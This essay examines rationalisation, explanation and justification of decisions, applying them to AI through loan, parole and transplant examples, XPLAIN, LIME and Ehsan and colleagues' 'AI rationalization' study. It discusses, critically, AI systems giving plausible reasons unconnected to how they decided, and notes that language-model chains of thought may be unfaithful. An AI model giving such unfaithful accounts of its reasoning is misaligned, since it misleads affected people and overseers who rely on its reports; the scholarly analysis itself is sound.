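# Human rationalisation and whether after-the-fact reasons can justify AI decisions

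## Explaining, justifying and rationalising a decision

Rationalisation means presenting a reason as what led to a decision when it did not. Whether such a reason can still justify the decision is an old question in ethics, law and the theory of knowledge. It now matters in practice because banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make or advise on decisions, and many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they work well enough to say why they gave a particular output. Engineers have built tools that supply reasons for such outputs afterwards, and a language model will give reasons for its own answers on request. Those reasons may be sensible and still have had nothing to do with the output. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much that matters, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

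### One refusal and three accounts of it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of Steve, whose loan application a bank's model rejects. Suppose a human loan officer had made the decision instead, and had turned Steve down after glancing at his address and disliking the neighbourhood. The file also showed that repayments on existing debts took up more than half of Steve's income, which would have worried any careful lender, but the officer never read that far. The next day Steve asks why he was rejected. The officer searches the file for a reason, finds the debts, and writes that the bank refused the loan because of them.

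A causal explanation states what produced a decision, and here it would mention the address. A justification gives reasons that show a decision to be acceptable by some standard, whether or not they produced it. Steve's debts justify the refusal by the standard of prudent lending. The officer's letter is a rationalisation because it presents the debts as the cause of the refusal, which they were not. Both cite the same fact, but someone giving the justification says, correctly, that the debts made refusal the right decision, while the officer says, falsely, that the bank refused because of them.

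The officer may remember the address and be lying, or he may by now believe his own letter. In that case he is confabulating, which means giving a sincere but false account of his own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives an example of how this could happen, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Smith. A vain man chooses a shop because there is a mirror in it, but it never consciously occurs to him that this is his reason. If someone asked him why he goes there, he would presumably mention the prices and believe his own answer.

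### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers of action distinguish the motivating reason for a decision, which is what in fact moved someone such as Steve's lender, from a normative reason, which is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" the decision, whoever made it and why. Jonathan Dancy warns against treating these as two kinds of thing. On his view, people are asking two questions about reasons, and one fact can answer both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Reasons for Action* (2016), illustrates this with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason for her to introduce it, and it may also be her reason for doing so. But if she is corrupt, her reason may be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In that case the reduction in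 obesity still favours the tax, but it did not move her. Derek Parfit adds that when a person acts for a normative reason, it becomes that person's motivating reason.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the gap between explaining and justifying a decision with the example of a blood donor. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. A donation van visits his university every month, and he knows that the transfusion service will test his blood and notify him if he has the disease. He could ask his doctor for a test but cannot be bothered, so he gives blood for the first time. His wish to know and his belief that donating would tell him fully explain what he did. In a limited sense he had a good reason, because the plan would work. But John knew that the doctor's test would work equally well without putting patients who receive blood at risk. He therefore had a motivating reason for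 donating but no adequate normative one.

John's case shows an explanation that fails to justify. The reverse case is the harder one for AI, and the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example. Lancelot does not much care about the rainforest, but he campaigns to save it because he hopes to impress Guinevere and marry her. His reasons are poor even on their own terms, since Guinevere is not impressed and marriage to her would make him miserable. But the rainforest is worth saving and the campaign may well help, so there are excellent reasons for what Lancelot does, even though they play no part in explaining why he does it.

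Other reasons can outweigh a normative reason. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it would cause someone present may be a stronger reason not to. A justification therefore has to show that the decision is still reasonable after weighing the considerations against it. Steve's debts might not justify the decision if he also had a wealthy guarantor.

Philosophers also disagree about whether facts a person did not know can affect what they ought to have done, which bears directly on reasons found afterwards. Suppose the debts had not been in the file and came to light a month later. Some philosophers hold that a fact affects what a person ought to do only if that person knows it or could reasonably know it. On that view, the late discovery would not show that the bank ought to have refused. Others, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains,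 distinguish what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given their own information. In the first sense, the debts count whenever anyone finds them. In the original case, the officer had the figures, so both camps can agree that the debts favoured refusal.

Not every cause of an action is a motivating reason for it. A person may snap at a colleague because they slept too little, but lack of sleep is not their reason for snapping. Daniel Dennett similarly separates two senses of "why": "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be. A model's refusal of a loan certainly has a "how come", but it is much less clear whether it has a "what for" of its own, apart from the aims of the people who built the model. Babic and colleagues doubt that machines in general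 have discernible motivations. The term "causal explanation" applies to both a loan officer's decision and a model's without settling whether the model has a purpose of its own.

### How an idea arises and what supports it

Philosophy of science has a parallel distinction. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which a thinker arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which the thinker sets out the grounds for it. The chemist August Kekulé told an audience in 1890 that the ring structure of benzene had come to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, and the daydream is not evidence for or against it. Reichenbach's own example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how the mathematician presents it to the public. The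 published proof comes later and leaves out the false starts, but readers don't fault it for this because they don't expect a proof to record how the theorem was found.

The comparison supports the view that good reasons are enough, but only partly, because Steve cannot check the bank's decision from a letter the way a reader can check a proof from the page. A letter about his debts does not show him whether the bank lends to people who have the same debts but live in a better area.

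Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, make a distinction that fits his case more closely. They separate having good reason for a belief (propositional justification) from holding the belief because of that reason (doxastic justification). A juror who has heard overwhelming evidence of the defendant's guilt, but believes in it only because of the defendant's face, has the first without the second. The usual view is that something is wrong with how the juror holds the belief, even though the evidence supports it. Not everyone agrees. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes in a client's innocence because of tarot cards and then works out a sound argument for it from the evidence, but who could not sustain the belief on the argument alone. Lehrer thought the lawyer knew the client was innocent, though many epistemologists disagree.

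Something similar holds for actions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) aims to find clearer tests for when an AI agent's behaviour counts as moral, and uses the example of a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Someone who gives because people are dying gets things right, but someone who gives the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes, or to look good, does not. Knoks and Slavkovik treat "right" as a property of the action and "fitting" as a property of the agent's response to the situation, and they group "justified" with "fitting". For Babic and colleagues, justification belongs to the decision and to the benefits and harms that follow from it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Steve's refusal and still sincerely disagree about whether it was justified.

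### Two words in AI research

The distinction between explanation and justification in AI goes back to medical expert systems, which apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) worked with an MIT program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. In spring 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud. Some questions were about its method, such as how it calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, and others were about whether that method made sense. One user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout answered on its behalf that it was because of upcoming surgery, which can make patients more sensitive to the drug.

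Programs of the time could answer questions about method by translating their code, or a trace of its execution, into English. They could not answer a user who asked about the reduction, because the code did not contain the medical knowledge behind the rule. The programmers had used that knowledge to write the rule but left it out because the code ran without it. Swartout compares this to baking from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His solution was an automatic programmer that built the advisor step by step from abstract goals, using a store of medical facts and a store of general methods. It recorded each step, and XPLAIN produced its justifications from that record.

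A justification in Swartout's sense was a reason that had shaped the program, though the program did not consult it when it gave advice. Later usage dropped the requirement that the reason had shaped the program. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) adopts a definition from the survey *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017), in which a justification explains why a decision is good and need not aim to describe how the system actually made it. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) used the word for plain-language accounts that help people without technical training judge a prediction. In its experiment, the accounts helped people tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

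The meanings of "explanation" and "justification" have never quite settled. *Asking Why in AI* begins from the common definition of an explanation as "a reason or justification", which does not separate the two. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, credit XPLAIN with one of the first attempts to separate them, but then describe the early systems as showing users the justification and not the explanation, the reverse of what Swartout reported. They also warn that telling users the country's best physicians supplied the program's knowledge is a justification of sorts, which may win trust without showing where the program goes wrong.

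### Where the dispute lies

Whether any account of a decision matches the process that produced the decision is a separate question from whether the reason it cites is a good one. Steve's case can illustrate all four combinations of answers.

| | The reason is good | The reason is bad |
|---|---|---|
| The account matches the process | The officer refused because of the debts and cites the debts | The officer refused because of the address and cites the address |
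| The account does not match the process | The officer refused because of the address and cites the debts | The officer refused because of the address and cites Steve's unlucky birthday |

Three of the cells are largely undisputed. An officer who refused because of the debts and says so has given Steve everything he could ask for. An officer who admits to refusing because of the address gives him grounds for a complaint, and nobody defends the birthday as a reason. The disputed cell is the lower left, where the reason is good but did not produce the decision. Lancelot's campaigning belongs there when someone defends it by pointing to the rainforest, and so does the corrupt minister's tax.

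The cases in that cell are quite different from one another. An officer could write candidly that the debts make refusal right, whatever moved him at the time, or he could falsely claim that they were his motive. Only the false claim is a rationalisation. The hidden cause also varies. It might be a prejudice or a mass of statistical weights that nobody can put into words, and a person might well tolerate one but not the other.

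A stated account can also match the process that produced the output more or less closely, and AI researchers call this degree of match faithfulness. Faithfulness cannot mean completeness, because Miller found across a large literature in philosophy and psychology that people hardly ever expect the whole cause of an event and instead pick out one or two causes from very many. The officer need not list every influence on his decision, but the reasons he cites must be among them.

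The phrase "post hoc" tends to blur these distinctions. It refers to when someone gave an account, not to whether the account is true. An officer who did refuse because of the debts, and correctly recalls it a week later, has given an accurate post-hoc explanation. An account given beforehand can be false. A bank may publish its lending criteria in January and ignore them in March, and the chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer is not necessarily accurate just because it comes first. The phrase has a bad reputation in AI largely because of surrogate models, which are simple models that engineers fit to a black box's outputs and use to explain them. Babic and colleagues call the resulting explanations rationalisations, and they object to the poor match between the simple model and the black box. They see no necessary fault in a justification that comes afterwards,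 because a justification is not a claim about what motivated anyone. Some justifications also have to wait for results. A hospital that aims to treat the sickest flu patients first can only find out later whether it did.

There are three views about the lower-left cell. Defenders of the equal opacity argument hold that AI may give post-hoc reasons because people's own accounts of their decisions are no more accurate. Babic and colleagues also compare the human mind to a black box, but they argue that a decision needs good normative reasons, and that a causal explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Their critics reply that an account which does not track what produced the decision cannot serve the purposes people need it for, such as exposing a prejudice or predicting the next case. The disagreement is partly empirical, since it depends on how well people know their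 own reasons and how closely an AI system's stated reasons match its workings. It also depends on whether a good reason can justify a decision it had no part in, and on what Steve wants an account for.

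## The case for holding AI to the standard set for people

Defenders of the equal opacity argument begin with the loan officer. An honest officer can be wrong about why he refused Steve, and most people would accept his letter anyway. If that is good enough for him, they ask, why demand more of a model? Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gave the argument its name, though he rejects it. It runs as follows:

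1. People cannot report much of what drives their decisions.
2. We accept the reasons they give all the same.
3. AI systems can give reasons that are at least as accurate.
4. So reasons of the same kind should be enough for AI.

A widely cited version of this argument comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They think there should be some right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they object to the kind of explanation that public bodies had begun to ask for. In the same year, a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might keep neural networks out of some uses for the time being, and that regulators in fields such as medicine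 and finance might have to give up some accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, nobody has ever required a human decision-maker to explain the workings of their own mind in this way.

### What people can report

They give lending as an example, quoting a researcher who thinks that much of a human credit check depends on the first few seconds and how much the lender likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person does better than an unshaven one. They also give examples from the courts. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome but has no precedent for it may search the case law until something seems to support it. When a judge passing sentence says how much weight each factor carried, the process that produced those weights remains obscure.

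In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner defends deep neural networks (DNNs) against several unfavourable comparisons with the human mind, including the complaint that they are inscrutable. He thinks the critics' comparisons are biased. An earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human performance. On opacity, Buckner cites experiments in which people sincerely gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had rejected. He concludes, in a passage that Peters quotes, that "unbiased assessments would score humans similarly to DNNs".

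This evidence supports a weaker claim than its defenders sometimes make. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues start by saying that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives but end by denying that human decisions are any more transparent than algorithmic ones. An officer who is often wrong about the effect of a first impression may still be right that he turned someone down for being bankrupt. Peters also argues that people who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards, whereas AI explanation systems do not.

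### The everyday form of reasons

It is hard to dispute that, in practice, people accept one another's reasons. Someone who has spent months deciding whether to buy a house will usually explain the choice in a few sentences, naming the factor that mattered most. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays in on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. A list of her brain states would not help anyone who wanted to know why she stayed in. Zerilli and colleagues hold that official decisions have the same form as Mary's, though the stakes may be higher and there may be more to consider.

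They argue that AI systems can already give something similar. One of their examples is a car insurer's model that predicts a driver's chance of an accident. An explanation of its decision could list the main factors and how strongly each one counted, with age and experience lowering the predicted risk and night driving raising it. Or it could describe what would have changed the result. For example, the driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Engineers can get such explanations by querying the model, without examining its internal structure.

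Zerilli and colleagues base this comparison on Dennett's theory that people can predict what something will do from three "stances". From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, they rely on what it is built to do, like a child who works a video recorder by pressing the buttons. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want, and expect it to act sensibly on those beliefs and desires.

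Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Someone could in principle predict its next move by tracing the current through its circuits or following millions of lines of code. But it is far quicker to suppose that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, rank the twenty or thirty legal moves from best to worst, and expect one of the top four. The stance is worth taking because it makes prediction easier, and people can use it without settling whether the computer really has beliefs.

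### Zerilli's predictive test

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) developed this into a test of when an account is good enough for judging whether a decision was justified. The account must be short enough for the person affected to understand. It must also let people predict the system's outputs from its inputs, including inputs new to the system. These predictions should be significantly better than chance, and no worse than those people can make from the reasons human decision-makers give.

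Zerilli uses prediction to check that a stated reason was really at work. If the officer refused Steve because of the debts, someone who knows this should be able to foresee what he will do with the next applicant who has similar debts. Zerilli expresses the link in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns what to do in pursuit of a goal. The system has an objective and an environment and must find a policy, meaning a rule for how to act. An observer sees the policy and works backwards:

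f(objective, environment) = policy

f⁻¹(policy) = objective, environment

A stated reason is in effect a hypothesis about the objective behind a decision, and an observer can test it by using it to predict behaviour. These tests cannot always single out one objective, because different objectives can lead to the same behaviour in all the cases the observer has seen.

In a simplified version of one of Zerilli's examples, a parole network rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores more than 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and as low-risk otherwise. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will rate an 18-year-old whose offence scored 7 as low-risk. If the network had learned to associate Hispanic heritage with high criminality, knowing that would be enough to challenge a score. Real systems can be easy to predict too. Dressel and Farid, whom Zerilli cites, studied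 an American risk tool that used 137 variables and found that they could predict its results from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

An explanation can pass Zerilli's test even when it shows that a decision was bad. Researchers applied LIME, which fits a surrogate model around a single output, to an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, and found that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. Zerilli counts this as a success for the explanation, because snow is plainly no reason to call an animal a wolf. His test therefore requires an explanation to be faithful to how the system behaves, but not to its inner workings. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that a simplified model can help people understand a system without being strictly true of it, as idealisations do in science. But he argues that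 understanding a model only by its function falls short of the aim of explainable AI.

In Steve's case, the test could miss the officer's prejudice. Suppose that most applicants with heavy debts live in the neighbourhood he dislikes. "He refuses people with heavy debts" would then predict his decisions well above chance, even if debts never influenced him. The prediction would fail for indebted applicants from neighbourhoods he likes and for applicants without heavy debts from the one he dislikes, who have the strongest complaint. Zerilli considers a similar mismatch, in which a model uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race, but the account cites race. He admits that this would be somewhat misleading but thinks it valuable if it predicts the scores. That account would at least draw attention to a racial pattern, whereas the one about debts would conceal the officer's prejudice.

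The human benchmark is also uncertain. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives, and that those reasons may rarely let anyone predict their choices. If so, doing no worse than people is a very low standard. He sees no basis for thinking that a machine's reasons would be less faithful, partly because the systems he has in mind are too simple to have deceptive motives. That argument is reasonable for a parole scorer trained on labelled examples, but it gives no such assurance about a language model that writes its own account of its decisions.

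Zerilli accepts that some cases need more than a short, predictive account. A medical system might learn that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia. A doctor who knew this could predict what the system would recommend. To judge whether the recommendation is sound, the doctor would also need to know that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, which probably explains their recovery.

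### "AI rationalization" in 2017

The year before Zerilli and colleagues published their argument, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built a system on similar reasoning. In *Rationalization*, they observed that people sometimes lack full access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, and that others still accept these as some insight into their minds. They proposed that machines do the same through "AI rationalization", which meant explaining a machine's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They said that the explanation need not reflect how the algorithm had decided, and accepted that users might sometimes need a more accurate one as well.

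Their test case was the arcade game *Frogger*, in which a frog has to get past cars and across floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played and then matched their remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 pairs. The engineers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generated similar sentences for any move in any situation. They then trained a neural network, of a type used at the time for machine translation, to turn the game state and the move into a sentence.

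The engineers tested the network on situations they had held back from training. On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, its sentences matched the correct rule in the grammar 69% to 80% of the time. Always using the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. But the grammar determined which rule was correct, so the scores measure roughly how often the network said what a human player would have said. The engineers did not compare the sentences with how the game-playing program had chosen its moves.

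In the user study, 53 adults imagined that they had to stay inside a protective dome and rely on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that behaved identically, in both success and failure. One gave rationalisations, such as having to wait for a gap in the boulders. Another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed the numerical values it had calculated. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfying they found these expressions. They put the rationalising robot first most often, and its ratings were significantly higher than those of the announcing robot (p = 0.0059) and the numerical one (p < 0.001). Participants liked being told why the robot did things, and one said that the robot felt like a friend.

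The study measured satisfaction. None of its robots gave an accurate account in plain, friendly language, so it could not show that people prefer a rationalisation to the truth told equally well. Participants also did not have to predict what the robot would do next, which Zerilli's test would require. One participant spoke of getting into the robot's mind, but the commentary was derived from the twelve players' thinking. The engineers planned to study how inaccurate rationalisations could become before users lost confidence. Language models now produce such commentary without a specially built grammar.

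### Acceptance, resignation and asking more of people

We accept people's reasons, but that does not show the reasons are good enough. People may put up with the officer's letter because nobody can observe his thinking and the bank cannot hire a more transparent kind of officer. With software, a more transparent option is sometimes available. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that simpler models are easier to inspect, but they do not want regulators to require them where deep networks make better decisions. That argument favours giving up some transparency for accuracy, and it would be just as strong if people understood their own motives perfectly.

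Software also allows checks that people do not. A bank can rerun its model on Steve's file with only the address changed, but it cannot have the officer meet Steve again as if for the first time. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had claimed that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people, but the querying methods they recommend give that claim some support.

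People also make decisions within institutions. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose objection Peters discusses, argues that judicial norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that these safeguards do enough. Rights of appeal are often narrow, appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness, and group members are often swayed simply because someone offers a justification, however poor. If Zerilli and colleagues are right, one natural conclusion is that we ask too little of people.

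Equal treatment could therefore come from asking more of people. A bank could have its officers score each application against published criteria before they see the address. This is consistent with the view of Zerilli and colleagues, who want the standard to depend on the stakes and to apply to people and machines alike. They favour both certification and regular monitoring for parole decisions or medical screening, but think certification alone may be enough for ranking web pages. Applying the same standard to both people and machines does not determine how high it should be, so a separate argument is needed to show that everyday reasons meet the right standard. Zerilli's later paper tries to provide one.

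They accept that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators should then hold it to what it can achieve. Researchers quoted in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, seem to draw the opposite lesson, warning that demanding more transparency from an algorithm than from less accurate people may harm social welfare. The two positions are compatible if the stricter standard applies to accuracy and fairness but not to explanation.

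### Different kinds of opacity

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI is at least as transparent as people, that may not be transparent enough for AI. On his view, we can tolerate not knowing exactly how people reach decisions because the hidden processes are safe, fairly stable and much the same from person to person, having evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals, so the same amount of opacity could conceal much greater dangers.

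Hill's most dramatic example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No human decision-maker, however opaque, would turn the universe into paper clips, but some theorists fear that an AI system might do so as a strange way of carrying out its instructions. Hill also has the more ordinary worry that AI may produce new forms of racism and new ways of hiding them, whereas human racism is at least predictable. In Steve's case, an experienced complaints handler would know to ask whether the officer had been put off by the address, but might never think to ask about some combination of shopping habits and phone settings. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

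Zerilli and colleagues can accept much of this. They already want stricter standards where more is at stake, and they could treat an erratic decider as a greater risk whether it is human or machine. Hill is closer to them than his title suggests, because he says we should not entrust decisions to new kinds of people either, if they were as varied, fast-changing and indifferent to human concerns as AI. The disagreement then depends on what particular systems are like. A credit model that stays fixed after installation is arguably more uniform than a hundred loan officers, and the bank can test it on thousands of past applications before using it. Those tests can include cases chosen to reveal unfamiliar kinds of discrimination. Uniformity among people also does little to help those harmed by a widely shared prejudice.

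This reply is much weaker for systems that will face untested situations. Success in predicting familiar cases is good evidence about unfamiliar ones only if the system keeps working in the same way, and Hill worries that it may not. Reasons that sound human could then make matters worse by hiding the parts of the process that ought to alarm people.

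## The case that good reasons are enough

Under the equal opacity argument, machines may rationalise because people do, so a bank's model could send Steve the kind of letter that the loan officer wrote. Babic and colleagues also liken the mind to a black box, but they would not accept that letter from either the model or the officer. They think the bank should show that refusing Steve was the right decision, without claiming to know what produced the refusal.

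### From explanation to justification

Babic and colleagues first argue that a report from LIME, or from a similar tool called SHAP, does not give the system's motivating reason, though the person who receives it expects it to. The surrogate model behind the report only has to match the black box around one case. If the bank ran LIME for another applicant, Stacey, it would get different weights, and Steve's weights might give the wrong result for her. Babic and colleagues don't think the report gives a good normative reason either, because an automated search for a close fit does not reliably pick out what matters morally.

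Two of them, Babic and Cohen, had made the first half of this case in an earlier article, *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They imagine a prisoner who is refused parole and asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk sees that everyone granted parole that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, so he gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. If they had all worn blue T-shirts instead, the clerk would have known not to give that as the reason, but LIME and SHAP work without that background knowledge.

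Babic and Cohen suggest a more honest answer. The clerk could say that nobody knows why the judge decided as she did, but that several grounds would support her decision, and one is that a diploma might have improved the prisoner's score. This answer still mentions the diploma, but it makes no claim about the judge's thinking, so it cannot mislead the prisoner about it. For the same reason, Babic and colleagues see no deceit in giving normative reasons after the fact.

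They also need to show that a normative reason is what people are owed, and they appeal partly to everyday practice. A parent who asks why a child threw a rock at a window wants to know why the child thought it was acceptable, not how the child picked up the rock and took aim. This example is weaker than it looks, because a description of arm movements is not a motivating reason. The parent may well want to know the child's motivating reason, such as being angry or trying to hit a wasp.

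Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts when patients will die. Explaining why the model predicted a particular date would not settle whether doctors should tell the patient that date, which is a question about the patient's dignity and autonomy.

Finally, Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system even if nobody can explain it. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They rely on clinical trials and on agencies that they believe care about safety. Understanding a system can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car.

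The sports car example also supports the case for transparency. Patients would stop trusting the algorithm because its transparency had revealed a fault. If the algorithm were a black box, the hospital could have given good medical reasons for most of its rankings, and drivers of red sports cars would have kept trusting a system that treated them unfairly. People can trust a system without understanding it, but understanding it helps them judge whether they should. Babic and colleagues still favour simple, readable models for critical decisions where such models work. They recommend justification mainly for systems too complex to replace with a simple model.

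### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues' main example is a system that ranks patients for transplants when kidneys are scarce. Tom is low on the list and demands to know why. They think the answer has to come from moral reasoning. Some considerations are about consequences, such as how badly Tom needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good-quality life he would gain compared with other patients. Others apply whatever the consequences, such as a rule that race and religion must never count. The organisation that runs the American transplant network already tries to balance such considerations.

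Babic and colleagues then make the case extreme. Of the 100 patients in the queue, fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The system puts all the White patients ahead of all the Black patients, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place. They reach this judgement without knowing how the system works, which is a strength of their approach because a serious injustice can be visible in the results even when nobody can interpret the model.

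Babic and colleagues consider what would follow if coin flips had settled everyone's position. The process would have been neutral, and someone could argue that the result was justifiable despite the racial divide. They think a random process might be acceptable for urgently distributing scarce vaccines, but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances. They don't say whether process or outcome should generally come first, because they suspect the answer depends on the context. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, a 2021 post that calls for "justifiable AI", says a lender cannot justify a refusal by saying that a random number generator did not pick the applicant, since lenders are expected to consider applications on their merits.

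The coin-flip defence also depends on what produced the queue. If the order were random, the chance of all fifty White patients coming first would be about 1 in 10²⁹, so anyone who saw the list should doubt that coins were flipped, and the hospital would need to prove that they were. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to rest on the process, the outcomes or both. But any justification that rests on the process includes a causal claim, and it fails if that claim is false.

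The case also shows that Tom's position, the racial pattern and the ranking procedure each need their own justification. Babic and colleagues separate patterns from procedures by extending their flu hospital example. The hospital treats the sickest first, but discovers that Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. It cannot tell why from the pattern alone. The White patients may be sicker, in which case the hospital's rule may still be sound, or staff may more often miss the illness in Black patients, in which case the rule is not doing what it was meant to do.

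Suppose the hospital switches halfway through to treating the poorest patients first, and most of the next group are Black. The full set of treated patients may look racially balanced, but the hospital has changed its rule and should say so and explain why. A good procedure can also go wrong for one person. If Tom's file contained another patient's test results, neither a fair rule nor a racially balanced outcome would justify his place in the queue.

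### Whether a machine could supply the justification

LIME and SHAP produce their reports automatically, but Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justification, at least for now, because facts alone cannot determine which ethical principle to adopt. They criticise the Moral Machine project, in which people played a game about whom a self-driving car should save and researchers tried to draw moral conclusions from the most common answers. The most common answer can be wrong, just as slavery in America was wrong however many people supported it. Babic and colleagues instead want people to test moral principles and public intuitions against each other, revising both until they fit together.

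This is a good argument against letting a machine choose the standard, but a less convincing one against letting it apply a standard that people have chosen. Once transplant officials have decided how much need, age and the chance of success should count, software could show Tom his score on each and how the scores add up, and a person could check the result. Muralidharan and Savulescu are more open to automation. They define algorithmic justifiability as an algorithm's own ability "to provide understanding about why the algorithm's decision is correct". Savulescu is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not simply between opposing camps.

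A bank that turns down thousands of applicants cannot have someone reason about each one from first principles. Babic and colleagues reduce this burden by making the duty to give a justification depend on the kind of decision. They would not expect a justification for each trade an algorithm makes on a financial market, but think people may have a right to one when scarce medical care is at stake. For decisions between these extremes, people could apply for a justification, much as they apply for an appeal.

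Automation could also remove a benefit of giving reasons. Babic and colleagues think that having to justify a decision may make people stop and think, and that society needs such moments when an AI system is deciding. But a language model can write a plausible defence of almost any ranking in seconds. If an official only skims that defence before signing it, Tom gets his letter without anyone having thought about his case.

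### Allied proposals

Babic and colleagues build on Robbins's suggestion in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the demand for an explanation should apply to a decision, not to the person or system that made it. On this view, it does not matter that the bank's model cannot explain itself, as long as there is an adequate explanation of why Steve should not get the loan.

Robbins also argued that if people already know which considerations are acceptable for a decision, they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on their college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that best picks out talented students. The reply is sound, but it makes individual decisions harder to justify.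 The school can tell a rejected applicant that grades and test scores are the right things to consider, but it has to rely on the model to claim that it weighed hers correctly.

Robbins moves further from Babic and colleagues in a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), which separates outputs that people can check from those they cannot. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right, so the doctor has no ethical need for an explanation. But no test can show that someone was the best candidate for a job. Even if the person does well, another applicant might have done better. In such cases, people need to evaluate the considerations that went into the choice.

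Robbins agrees that post-hoc tools cannot supply these considerations. He compares using one to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to any of its members. But he would avoid black boxes wherever interpretability is required, while Babic and colleagues would allow the black box if the bank could justify its decisions. If Robbins is right about loans, showing that Steve's debts were a good reason to refuse him would not be enough, because the bank would still have to know which considerations its model had used.

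In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) argue that organisations should publish the goals a system is designed to serve and the grounds for those goals. If a bank did this before Steve applied, it would find it harder to search his file afterwards for a convenient reason, because Steve could compare the reason in his letter with the published goals.

Henin and Le Métayer argue, in Brandes's summary (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026), that explaining an algorithmic system is not enough to make it legitimate, and that the key requirements are that people can justify its decisions and contest them. Alfrink and colleagues describe contestable AI as open to human intervention during design and development as well as after a decision. Steve should therefore be able to dispute the bank's figure for his debts, and perhaps also the rule that makes the figure decisive. Gillis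 and Simons argue that the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom. They want more attention to the accountability of whole systems and less to technical explanations for isolated individuals.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, turn these ideas into guidance for designers. They say that a justification should be:

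- normative, setting out the values and intentions behind the system;
- argumentative, including the views of different people with a stake in it;
- challengeable, inviting readers to reflect and object;
- relational, suited to the relationship between the institution and the person it is addressing.

Kolářová and Schmude illustrate this with a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Its deployment was halted in 2020. One example gives arguments for and against the view that misclassification could harm jobseekers. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said guided the system's development. They suggest adding a second sheet on whether the system met those principles in practice.

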